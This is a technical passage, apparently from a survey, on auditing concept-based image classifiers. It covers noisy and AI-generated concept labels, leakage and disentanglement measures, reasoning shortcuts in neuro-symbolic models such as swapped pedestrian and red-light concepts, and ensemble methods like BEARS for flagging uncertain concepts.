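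Random flips don't strictly meet this condition. Misses occur only among red objects and false alarms only among the others, so the errors are related to any activation that tracks redness. With 25% of labels flipped, the best-fitting detector returns about 0.75 for red objects and 0.25 for others. Its answers at a threshold of 0.5 are still right, which explains the 98%, but its outputs cover only half the range they should. The study found about as many significant correlations between the flips and individual activations as chance would produce, or fewer, perhaps because no single activation carries much information about a concept.

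Even random errors can be harmful if misses and false alarms aren't equally likely. If the labels missed 60% of red objects at random and contained no false alarms, the best activation for a red object would be 0.4, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would never report red.

Grounding DINO has the highest concept accuracy of the three AI models, but its fixed-head accuracy is 4%, when guessing would give 2.8%. Both can be true because one wrong attribute is enough to get the class wrong. For example, a detector might get every colour and shape right but give all textures activations below 0.5 and always rank the true one last. It would be right about nine concepts out of ten, but a fixed head that picked the highest-scoring texture would misclassify every object.

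The researchers suggest choosing between AI models by how strongly their label errors correlate with the network's activations. They prefer Grounding DINO because its average correlation was the lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The fixed head ranks the three in the opposite order. It seems a better guide, since the correlations are almost equal and computing them requires the true labels anyway.

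Comparing the learned directions with reference directions is no more reliable here. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 for both Grounding DINO and the randomly flipped labels, although one set of concepts was nearly useless to the fixed head and the other was nearly perfect.

The AI models' poor results may not carry over to real photographs, which look much more like their training data than shapes on a white background do. The good result for random errors may not carry over either. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels for the CUB birds and then trained a whole concept bottleneck model on them:

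| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 74.3 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.4 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 |

The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, their accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all among these damaged concepts. The head was also damaged, since replacing every concept activation with the correct value brought species accuracy to only 53.1%, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels.

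The difference may be partly because the shapes study trained only a linear layer on a frozen network, while Park and colleagues trained the whole network. A linear layer has little capacity to memorise individual errors. Another possible reason is that many bird attributes are rare, so a 40% flip rate produces far more false positives than true positives. If a concept is present in 5% of images, only about one in 14 "present" labels is correct after the flips. Each of the ten shape concepts, by contrast, is present in at least a quarter of objects if the combinations are equally common.

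### Estimating the damage without labels

The shapes study also proposes a way to detect unsuitable concept images without concept labels for the task. The auditor trains a second classifier, called a domain discriminator, to tell the images used to learn a concept from the task images, based on the frozen network's activations. If its error rate on new images is ε, the estimated divergence between the two sets is

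d = 2(1 − 2ε)

If the discriminator can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, d is 1, and if it is never wrong, d is 2. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) attributes this approximation to earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. It is useful because of a bound from the same line of research:

error on task images ≤ error on concept images + d/2 + λ

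Here λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both sets of images. If λ is small, concepts that work on their own training images should also work on task images that the frozen network represents similarly.

The researchers computed d for all 16 pairings of the four sets of shape images and compared it with the actual change in concept error from one set to the other. The correlation was above 0.9, but four of the pairings match a set with itself, which raises the correlation because both quantities are then close to zero. The other 12 reuse the same four sets. The researchers also paired two sets of real images, CUB and Broden (a collection of labelled objects and textures), and found a correlation above 0.85. Two datasets give only four pairings, two of which match a dataset with itself, so the evidence comes almost entirely from a few sets of synthetic shapes.

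The comparison also used the absolute change in error, which treats improvement and deterioration alike, even though some concepts improved. Those learned from images with at least one matching object did better on the task than on their own training images (89% against 82%). The procedure also needed some labels, because the examples without a concept came from the task images and the researchers had to know which of those images lacked it.

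The method assumes that a concept means the same thing in both sets, even if it looks different. If "striped" covers any parallel lines in one set and only diagonal stripes in the other, no single rule fits both and λ is large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) warns that adaptation can't be expected to succeed in such cases. The CUB photographs are an extreme example, because their class-level and per-image labels describe the same pictures, so d is zero, yet the labels often disagree.

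Because the divergence compares inputs, it can also raise false alarms. If all the concept images had grey backgrounds and all the task images had white ones, a discriminator could separate them perfectly. The divergence d would then be 2, and the bound would allow any error up to 100%, even if the concepts worked just as well on white backgrounds. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) criticises such worst-case measures because real shifts aren't designed to defeat a particular classifier.

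A high divergence is therefore better treated as a reason to label some task images than as an estimate of the error. Labelling 100 images should be enough to detect a fall in a concept's accuracy from 98% to 77%, because the standard error at 77% is about 4 percentage points.

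## Photographs labelled by vision-language models instead of people

Labelling 100 bird photographs takes 11,200 answers, 112 for each photograph. An auditor may prefer to use a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. Such models did badly in the shapes study but may do better on photographs. In April 2025, Debole and colleagues compared labels from three vision-language models with reference labels, and then examined concept bottleneck models trained on AI labels.

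### Label quality on rooms, faces and birds

The study used three datasets:

- **Shapes3D** contains computer-drawn rooms with one object in each. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to tell whether the object is a red pill.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "moustache" and "eyeglasses". The task is to predict the person's gender.
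- **CUB** is the bird dataset, with its usual 112 attributes and 200 species.

Grounding DINO searched each image for the concepts, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model that accepts images, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. The researchers used some of the reference labels to fit a rule for each concept that turned CLIP's similarity scores into labels. This gave CLIP an advantage.

The table gives precision, the share of a labeller's answers that are right, followed by recall. Both are percentages averaged over the concepts.

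| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The paper calls these "macro" figures, which usually means that each one averages the results for "present" and "absent" labels. If so, guessing would score about 50% on CelebA, and Grounding DINO's face labels are barely better than that. The Shapes3D figures are too low to be such averages and probably cover only "present" labels. Each scene has five of the 42 concepts, so guessing would give a precision of about 12%, and LLaVA's 13% is no real improvement.

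Debole and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model does better with phrases it has often met in training, such as hair colours, and with images that resemble its training data. They think these models can probably recognise colours and simple shapes, so they suspect that the artificial look of the Shapes3D scenes causes the labelling errors.

The concept names may be just as much of a problem. Shapes3D has eight object sizes, including "slightly big", "big" and "very big", and a person who saw only one scene couldn't tell these apart either. CelebA's concepts include "attractive" and "big nose", which are partly matters of opinion.

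### Labellers that know the species

The CUB result is suspiciously good. Saralajew and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' per-image labels match the class-level ones only about 82% of the time, and Grounding DINO seems to have done better.

Information about each image's class may have helped the labelling models. Debole and colleagues named the class at the start of their question to LLaVA, so the model could answer from general information about black terns, with little use of the photograph. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which introduced the Grounding DINO method, goes further and prompts the detector only with concepts listed for the image's class. If every other concept counts as absent, the detector has little chance of marking an absent concept as present.

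Debole and colleagues don't say whether they kept this restriction, but their figures suggest that they did. About a fifth of the CUB labels are "present". If a labeller finds 80% of the attributes a species has and never reports one it lacks, its recall is 80% for "present" and 100% for "absent", or 90% on average. Its average precision is then 98%, close to the 97% reported for Grounding DINO. A labeller with no false alarms and an average recall of 66% would have an average precision of 93%, close to the 92% reported for LLaVA. Both models therefore seem to have made almost no false alarms, even on attributes as subtle as a buff nape, which is hard to believe of a labeller that didn't know the species.

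In an audit, it is better to leave out a concept that nobody asked about than to count it as absent. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) recommends the same for training. In its experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, treating such concepts as unknown reduced task accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Two measures of what else a concept carries

Even with perfect labels, checking each concept against its own label can miss unwanted information in its activation. Suppose a "bangs" activation is 0.9 for dark-haired people with bangs, 0.7 for fair-haired people with bangs, 0.3 for dark-haired people without them and 0.1 for fair-haired people without them. Its accuracy and AUROC for bangs are perfect, but the activation also encodes hair colour, which the head can use. Debole and colleagues use two main measures to find such information.

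The **leakage score** compares how well the true concepts and the learned ones predict the task label:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, weakest first.
2. Train one simple classifier to predict the task label from the first true concept, and another to predict it from the first learned activation. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on.
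3. At each step, subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Count negative gaps as zero.
4. Divide the average gap by 1 minus the average F1 score of the true concepts.

For example, suppose the true concepts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in the three steps, and the learned ones score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, because a negative gap counts as 0, and they average 0.13. The true concepts average 0.67, so the leakage score is 0.13/(1 − 0.67), or 0.4. A score of 0 means that the activations never predict the task better than the true concepts do.

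**Disentanglement** measures whether an activation carries information about one concept or several. The auditor trains a model to predict every true concept from all the activations, and records how much each activation contributes to predicting each concept. For one activation, these contributions become shares P that add up to 1, and

D = 1 + sum of P × log(P)

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, an activation that helps to predict only "bangs" scores 1. One that contributes equally to "bangs" and "blond hair" scores 0.5, and one that contributes equally to all four scores 0. The model's score is a weighted average over its activations.

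The disentanglement score doesn't depend on concept names, so a "bangs" activation that tracked only hair colour would also score 1. A good detector can score lower when concepts occur together in the data, as baldness and beards might.

The two measures overlap. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Debole and colleagues tested the leakage score on simulated concepts. Random activations scored 0.02, while activations that mixed 16 true concepts scored about 0.6, even though they contained nothing beyond those concepts.

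### Good predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues trained five kinds of model on each dataset. One learned from the reference labels and another from LLaVA's labels. The other three were LaBo, which feeds CLIP's scores directly to the head, LF-CBM, which trains a detector to reproduce those scores, and VLG-CBM, which learns from Grounding DINO's labels. The table also includes AUROCs from a later paper by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), *Concepts Worth Having*, for most of these kinds of model.

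| Dataset | Source of concepts | Task F1 | Concept score, 2025 | Concept AUROC, 2026 | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |
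| CelebA | Reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CUB | Reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
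| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The 2025 paper describes its concept score as AUROC, but an AUROC of 0.31 would be much worse than guessing, and the 2026 paper reports 0.72 for the same kind of model on the same data. The 2025 scores look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, where the score for guessing equals the share of inputs with the concept, here about 12% to 22%. If so, 0.5 is the chance level only in the 2026 column.

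Task accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how good a model's concepts are. On CelebA, every model that learned from AI labels predicts gender at least as well as the one trained on reference labels, yet its concepts are much worse. On Shapes3D, LF-CBM detects the red pill almost perfectly, although its concepts are only moderately better than chance.

A concept can follow its own label well and still carry other information. The model trained on CelebA's human labels has an average AUROC of 0.93 but a leakage score of 0.41. "Big lips" and "bald" seem to contribute most to the leakage. Even with all 39 concepts included, every model's learned activations predict gender better than the true labels do, so some of the extra information must come from outside those 39 concepts.

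LLaVA's leakage of 0.99 on CelebA may come from how it was questioned. The question about each concept apparently began by stating the class, which in CelebA is the person's gender. If LLaVA then answered "heavy makeup" or "necktie" from the gender instead of the picture, a detector trained on its labels would learn to detect gender in place of many of the concepts.

A low leakage score isn't always a good sign. As Debole and colleagues point out, a model that predicts the task poorly tends to have little leakage. This probably explains Grounding DINO's score of 0.06 on Shapes3D. On CUB, a perfect species look-up would score 0 because it would reproduce the reference labels exactly.

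Debole and colleagues write in the abstract that "concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated", but their results better support a claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that task accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. In the journal version, they calculated rank correlations across 75 trained models. Concept accuracy correlated strongly with disentanglement (0.86), while leakage was unrelated to disentanglement and tended to rise with task accuracy (0.64). The 75 models are five runs of each row in the table, so they provide much less evidence than 75 independent models would.

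### Auditing a model against its own teacher

Checking a model against labels from the same labeller used to train it measures how well the model reproduces that labeller's output, including its mistakes. In the shapes study, the detector trained on CLIP's labels was right only 56% of the time but agreed with 79% of CLIP's labels. For the detector trained on DINOv3's labels, the figures were 58% and 85%.

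Auditing a concept detector against a vision-language model's labels usually overstates the detector's accuracy, but not always. The detector trained on Grounding DINO's labels agreed with 74% of them but was right 85% of the time, presumably because it didn't learn all of the labeller's errors.

If a detector matches the labeller on a share A of yes-or-no labels, and a share L of the labeller's labels are correct, the detector's accuracy must be between A + L − 1 and 1 − |A − L|. For example, if the detector matches 95% of the labels and 90% of the labels are correct, its accuracy is between 85% and 95%. To estimate L, people have to label some of the images, and the auditor can then check the detector directly against those human labels.

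Switching to a labeller from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 AI-written descriptions matched their images. It had drafted the reference descriptions, so the researchers added Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge. The two models agreed on 97.4% of the descriptions, but GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 92.8%. Claude must therefore have agreed with GPT-5.2 in at least 64% of the cases where GPT-5.2 and people disagreed. People may have been wrong in some of these cases, but agreement between two models can't replace a human check.

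### Newer labellers

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 comparison with the best models of 2026. Narrower tests suggest that the gap has shrunk but not closed.

*DifFRACT* (2026) used Qwen3.6, an open model, to label AI-generated images. In four of five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In experiments with one annotator, the model agreed with the annotator at least 81% of the time on three questions about colour and negation, but 72% on counting and 63% on whether a reflection had disappeared.

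*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) tested three smaller open models on detecting 67 privacy-related attributes in photographs. The models rarely missed an attribute that people had marked, but they reported many that people hadn't. The paper notes that people may have overlooked some of these, since labelling so many attributes is tiring.

Unusual images are a harder test, and they matter most to an auditor who wants to know whether a detector looks at a bird's crown or infers its colour from the species. On yes-or-no questions in *CDH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was right about 93.3% of ordinary images but only 63.7% of images that defy common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% on ordinary images and 90.3% on unusual ones, but it did worse on the unusual images when the questions were multiple choice (81.7%, against 89.0%).

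*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading text alters a model's answers about an image more easily than changes to the image do. When asking a model to label a photograph, an auditor should therefore not name the photograph's class, even though naming it may raise agreement with the reference labels.

A few hundred human labels can still greatly improve concept predictions. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues estimate each concept in a new image from human-labelled images that CLIP or DINOv3 represents similarly. With human concept labels for 340 training images, their method reached a concept AUROC of at least 0.95 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.72 for the best model that used only AI labels. On photographs of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven lesion types, the models without human concept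 labels scored between 0.50 and 0.57. With 340 human-labelled images, the method scored between 0.88 and 0.92, about the same as a standard model trained on all the expert labels (0.91).

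## Digits and driving scenes: wrong concepts that satisfy the rules

In the shapes study, a head with fixed rules exposed wrong concepts that a trained head had adapted to. But even a model whose rules are fixed throughout training can learn wrong concepts, if they satisfy the rules. In many neuro-symbolic models, a neural network computes the concepts, and rules written by people turn them into a prediction. Training changes only the network, usually with task labels and no concept labels.

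Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain why this often isn't enough. If different concept values lead to the same prediction, the network can learn the wrong values and still get every training example right. They call this a reasoning shortcut.

### Wrong digits, right sums

Suppose a model has to add two handwritten digits. Its network classifies each digit separately, and a rule adds the results. The training data contain only two pairs: a 4 and a 5, labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2, labeled 5.

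The network could classify all four digits correctly, but it could also classify 2s as 4, 3s as 1, 4s as 3 and 5s as 6, because 3 + 6 is 9 and 1 + 4 is 5. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 assignments fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. The mistake only becomes visible with a new pair, such as a 2 and a 4, for which this network would give 7 instead of 6.

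In general, the number of shortcuts is

(number of assignments α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Here g is a combination of true concept values, α(g) is the combination that the network outputs for it, and β applies the rules. The 1 stands for the correct assignment. The formula covers only networks that always output the same values for the same true combination.

Marconato and colleagues use this count to identify four conditions that affect whether shortcuts exist. One is the rules themselves. If every combination of concepts gives a different answer, there are no shortcuts, as long as the training data cover all the combinations. Each of the 36 shape classes matched only one combination, which is why a fixed head was a good test there. Another condition is the training data. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two sums above leaves only the correct assignment.

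The training objective and the network's architecture also limit which wrong concepts it can learn. If the network has to reconstruct each picture from its concepts, it can't give two different digits the same value, though it could still learn the wrong assignment above. A network that processes both pictures together could swap the two digits without changing the sum, but one that classifies each picture separately can't.

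Training on several tasks at once can also remove shortcuts. But a network trained on both the sum and the product of each of the two pairs above could still classify 4s as 5 and 5s as 4, because neither depends on order. So Marconato and colleagues are wrong that these two tasks leave only the correct assignment for these pairs. A third task, predicting whether the first digit is larger, would rule out this swap.

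Developers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. A program called countrss estimates how many a task allows, while *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how to check whether there are any. Ruling out swaps between two concepts isn't enough, because three or more may still exchange meanings in a circle. Checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete in the general case, so no known method does it quickly for every set of rules.

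### A pedestrian or a red light

More training data won't always help. The usual example, from the dashcam dataset BDD-OIA, uses a simplified rule that says to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the training data contain four equally common kinds of scene, showing only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. These already cover every combination.

A model that swaps the two concepts predicts a red light when there is only a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when there is only a red light. It still stops in both scenes, and the swap makes no difference in the other two. The model therefore has 100% task accuracy, but each concept is right in only two of the four scenes and has zero correlation with its label.

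Another wrong model reports both a pedestrian and a red light whenever the car should stop:

| Model | Task accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Correlation with own concept label | Correlation with "stop" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Swaps the concepts | 100 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Reports both for every stop | 100 | 75 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The 0.58 in the last column is a point-biserial correlation. In the correct model, "pedestrian" is active in two of the three stop scenes and inactive in the one other scene, so its averages are 2/3 and 0. Its standard deviation is 0.5 and three-quarters of the scenes are stops, so the correlation is (2/3)/0.5 × √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.58. Swapping the names doesn't change any of these numbers.

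An audit against task labels therefore can't separate the swapped model from the correct one, and it gives the best score to the model that uses the same concept for pedestrians and red lights. Separating all three requires an audit against concept labels. The fatigue study had only task labels for learning and auditing its concepts. Its rules also had learned weights, and Marconato and colleagues note that a model can have far more shortcuts when it learns its rules as well as its concepts.

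Two checks can catch some shortcuts without concept labels. The model that predicts both concepts for every stop produces only two of the four combinations, which is suspicious if all four are common on the road. If red lights are known to be much more common than pedestrians, a model that swaps them will predict too many pedestrians. In the example, however, red lights and pedestrians are equally common and the swapped model produces all four combinations, so it passes both checks.

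The swap becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network and may drive through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In the scene with only a pedestrian, the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. With only a red light, the ambulance stops unnecessarily. The network's task accuracy in emergencies is 50%.

Under this small rule, the network can output any of the three "stop" combinations for each of the three kinds of stop scene. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that satisfy the rule, and 26 of them are shortcuts that get the concepts wrong. For the full set of driving rules, with 21 concepts, the number of shortcuts has more than 900 digits.

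An extra rule can help. Under a rule that red and green lights never appear together, the network can't report a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. But someone has to think of the rule, and the training data have to include such scenes.

### BEARS: detectors that disagree on purpose

Ordinary neuro-symbolic models are usually very confident in their concepts, even when the data don't determine which concepts are correct. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) tried to make the models uncertain about those concepts rather than remove the shortcuts.

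BEARS trains several concept detectors, one after another, and averages their outputs. Each new detector maximises

fit to the task labels + γ₁ × difference from the ensemble average + γ₂ × its own uncertainty

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the three terms. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a scene contains only a pedestrian, but the first detector assigns 100% probability to only a red light. If the second detector does the same, the difference is 0. If the second assigns 100% to only a pedestrian, the average gives each possibility 50%, and the difference is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two detectors. Both detectors stop the car, so the ensemble does too, but the ensemble is now uncertain about the reason.

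The researchers tested BEARS on four datasets. Two use sums of handwritten digits, one uses patterns of coloured shapes, and the fourth, BDD-OIA, uses driving scenes. In the simpler digit dataset, the training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the network can report only digits from 0 to 4. To get the first two sums right, the network must classify 0 and 1 correctly. But it can get the other two right by classifying 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

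On this dataset, three common kinds of neuro-symbolic model got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Marconato and colleagues measured overconfidence with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

| Concept calibration error | Model alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
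|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, familiar sums | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| DeepProbLog, new sums | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss, familiar sums | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss, new sums | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, familiar sums | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, new sums | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

An ordinary ensemble also trains several networks, but doesn't push them towards different concepts under the same rules. The table suggests that this push accounts for most of the improvement. For the models alone, the calibration error for the sums themselves was 0.02 or less on familiar sums, so confidence in the task prediction did not reveal the problem there. On new sums it was at least 0.92, because the models were confident but almost always wrong.

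On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the concept calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still high. The paper also reports much lower errors for groups of concepts, between 0.02 and 0.14. The overall and group figures can't be averages of the same per-concept errors, because the overall figure would then fall within the range of the group figures.

A lower calibration error doesn't prove that a model is uncertain about the right concepts. A model that was 40% confident in every digit and right 40% of the time would have an error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the bad concepts. Uncertainty for each digit is more informative. According to the paper's main text, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, the only settled one. But an appendix lists 1 as settled too, and the four sums confirm this, so the uncertainty about 1 appears to be a false alarm.

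The result also depends on how γ₁ and γ₂ are tuned. The detectors tended to settle on the same shortcut when these values were low, while high values made them disagree more but could make them worse at the task. Training time grows with the number of detectors, which was five for most datasets and 20 for BDD-OIA.

### Newer ways to express the uncertainty

BEARS needs several detectors because most neuro-symbolic models treat concepts as independent given the image. If such a model gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each when there is only a pedestrian, it gives "neither" a probability of 0.25 and so would predict "go" a quarter of the time. An ensemble of detectors can instead put half its probability on "only a pedestrian", half on "only a red light" and none on "neither".

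van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, do this with a single model. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, taking into account those already revealed. If it first reveals "no pedestrian", it can then make "red light" certain, so that the car still stops. They argue that earlier approaches, including BEARS, can be hard to scale to large problems. Marconato and colleagues report that the diffusion model matches or beats BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy for unfamiliar data.

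In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) produce a set of possible concept values for each input instead of probabilities. They use labelled examples to make the sets large enough to contain the true values at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, and then remove combinations that conflict with the possible task predictions. The swapped driving model is confidently wrong about each concept half the time, so a 90% set would have to allow both "present" and "absent" for each one. If "stop" is the only possible action, the method can remove the combination in which both concepts are absent, leaving three.

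A set that large is a clear warning. But the method needs concept labels, so it can't replace an audit when there are none, and an auditor who has labels can measure concept accuracy directly.

### Undetermined concepts and wrong concepts

BEARS works without concept labels, so it could serve as a label-free proxy. Its uncertainty indicates which concepts the rules and task labels leave undetermined, but not which concepts are wrong.

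Suppose an ensemble consists of the correct driving model and the swapped one. When there is only a pedestrian or only a red light, the two models disagree and each concept gets 0.5. When there are both or neither, they agree. The ensemble is useful because it is uncertain in exactly the scenes where the swapped model is wrong, but you can't tell from its output which model is correct. Even if a carmaker already used the correct model, the ensemble would still flag that model's concepts as uncertain in those scenes.

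Concepts can also be wrong when all the detectors agree. Suppose every red traffic light in the training images has a queue of braking cars in front of it, and no other scene has one. Detectors that respond to brake lights will then give the same concept values on those images as detectors that respond to traffic lights. BEARS rewards detectors for giving different values, not for reaching the same value for different reasons, so all its detectors could learn to respond to brake lights. They would then all miss a red light at an empty junction.

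The question for the fatigue detector was which people its concepts don't work for. Whether the training rules and labels determine a concept doesn't depend on the person, so that alone can't show that the concepts fail for someone like P005. The ensemble's uncertainty can still vary between people, but some of this variation may come from noisy recordings, so it helps to separate the uncertainty due to noise from the rest.

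### Choosing which concepts to label

A few concept labels can rule out wrong concepts that satisfy the rules. One labelled scene with only a pedestrian is enough to reject the swapped driving model. If the network treats all scenes of the same kind alike, three labelled scenes, one for each kind of stop, are enough to rule out all 26 wrong assignments. With 21 concepts, labelling every combination is impractical, so it matters which images people label first.

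Marconato and colleagues tested whether BEARS could help with this choice on the dataset of coloured shapes. Each image contains three objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours. Given two images with a common pattern, such as "all the same colour", the model has to determine whether a third image follows it. The rules don't depend on any particular colour or shape, so a model can label red objects as blue, or even treat colours as shapes, without making mistakes on the task.

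The researchers first gave DeepProbLog labels for ten red squares. They then repeatedly picked the ten objects whose combination of shape and colour was most uncertain, and revealed the true shape and colour of each. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 of these labels. It levelled off at about 75% whether they chose objects by the ordinary model's uncertainty or at random. Task accuracy was high throughout, so it could not be used to tell which strategy was working.

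A simpler strategy may work as well when the concepts are easy to tell apart. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained the network to classify inputs by their similarity to labelled examples, which served as prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a geometric-pattern task. These results aren't directly comparable with the BEARS experiment, but they suggest that an auditor should start by labelling at least one example of every concept. Starting with ten red squares, for example, leaves two of the three colours and two of the three shapes unlabelled.

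Shortcuts are harder to prevent in real driving scenes. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. A pedestrian may take up only a small part of a dashcam image, and a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts while getting other combinations wrong.

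## Swapping concept detectors and measuring their disagreement

The fatigue study did not provide a way to check concepts once the detector is in use and no more labels are available. In June 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, who both worked on that study, explored one possibility, which is to train the same model several times from different random starting points and compare the copies. Unlike the detectors in BEARS, which are deliberately trained to differ, these copies differ only by chance, so if they disagree on a concept, training probably didn't determine that concept.

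### Exchanging detectors and heads

The swap test connects the detector of model B to the head of model A, which uses the same list of concepts. The swap drop is head A's accuracy with its own detector minus its accuracy with detector B. If the "black wings" output tracks the same feature in both detectors, head A should work about equally well with either. But if detector A's "black wings" output actually tracks a hooked beak, head A will make more mistakes with detector B.

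Measuring the drop in accuracy requires task labels but no concept labels. An auditor without any labels could still count how often a swap changes the prediction. Both measurements require the models to share a set of concepts, which the concept labels used in training normally provide. The fatigue detector had no concept labels, so its concepts may have changed direction from one training run to the next. Swapping its parts could therefore ruin its accuracy even if every copy worked equally well with its own head.

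Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five ordinary concept bottleneck models on the CUB bird dataset, fitting each model's detector and head jointly. The models identified the species correctly 70.7% of the time with their own heads and 70.2% across the 20 possible swaps, a drop of 0.49 points. Two other training methods gave drops of 0.84 and 0.64 points.

Individual swaps varied much more than these averages suggest because one of the five detectors was weaker than the rest. Giving it to another model's head cut that head's accuracy from 71.6% to 66.9%, while the weak detector's own head improved from 67.5% to 71.1% when it received a better detector. Keeping the detector and changing only the head is a cleaner comparison. In the published results, this lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points for each of the five detectors, so they are close to interchangeable.

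The paper also reports 95.7% agreement, which is between the two detectors according to the text but with the concept labels according to the table. The table is probably right, since the same column in the next experiment clearly refers to labels. If each detector matches 95.7% of the yes-or-no labels, the two must agree with each other at least 91.4% of the time, so they agree closely under either definition.

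The next experiment used computer-drawn shapes with ten concepts: three shapes, three colours, two sizes and two positions. The task had five classes based on shape and colour. The researchers varied the weight of the concept labels in training.

| Weight on concept labels | Task accuracy, own head (%) | Task accuracy, swapped (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Head's accuracy on true concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
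| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |

At the lowest weight, a swapped model does no better than guessing, which gives about 20% with five classes, although every model is nearly perfect with its own head. The concept accuracies are even worse than they look, because each picture has exactly four of the ten concepts and a detector that always predicted "absent" would score 60%.

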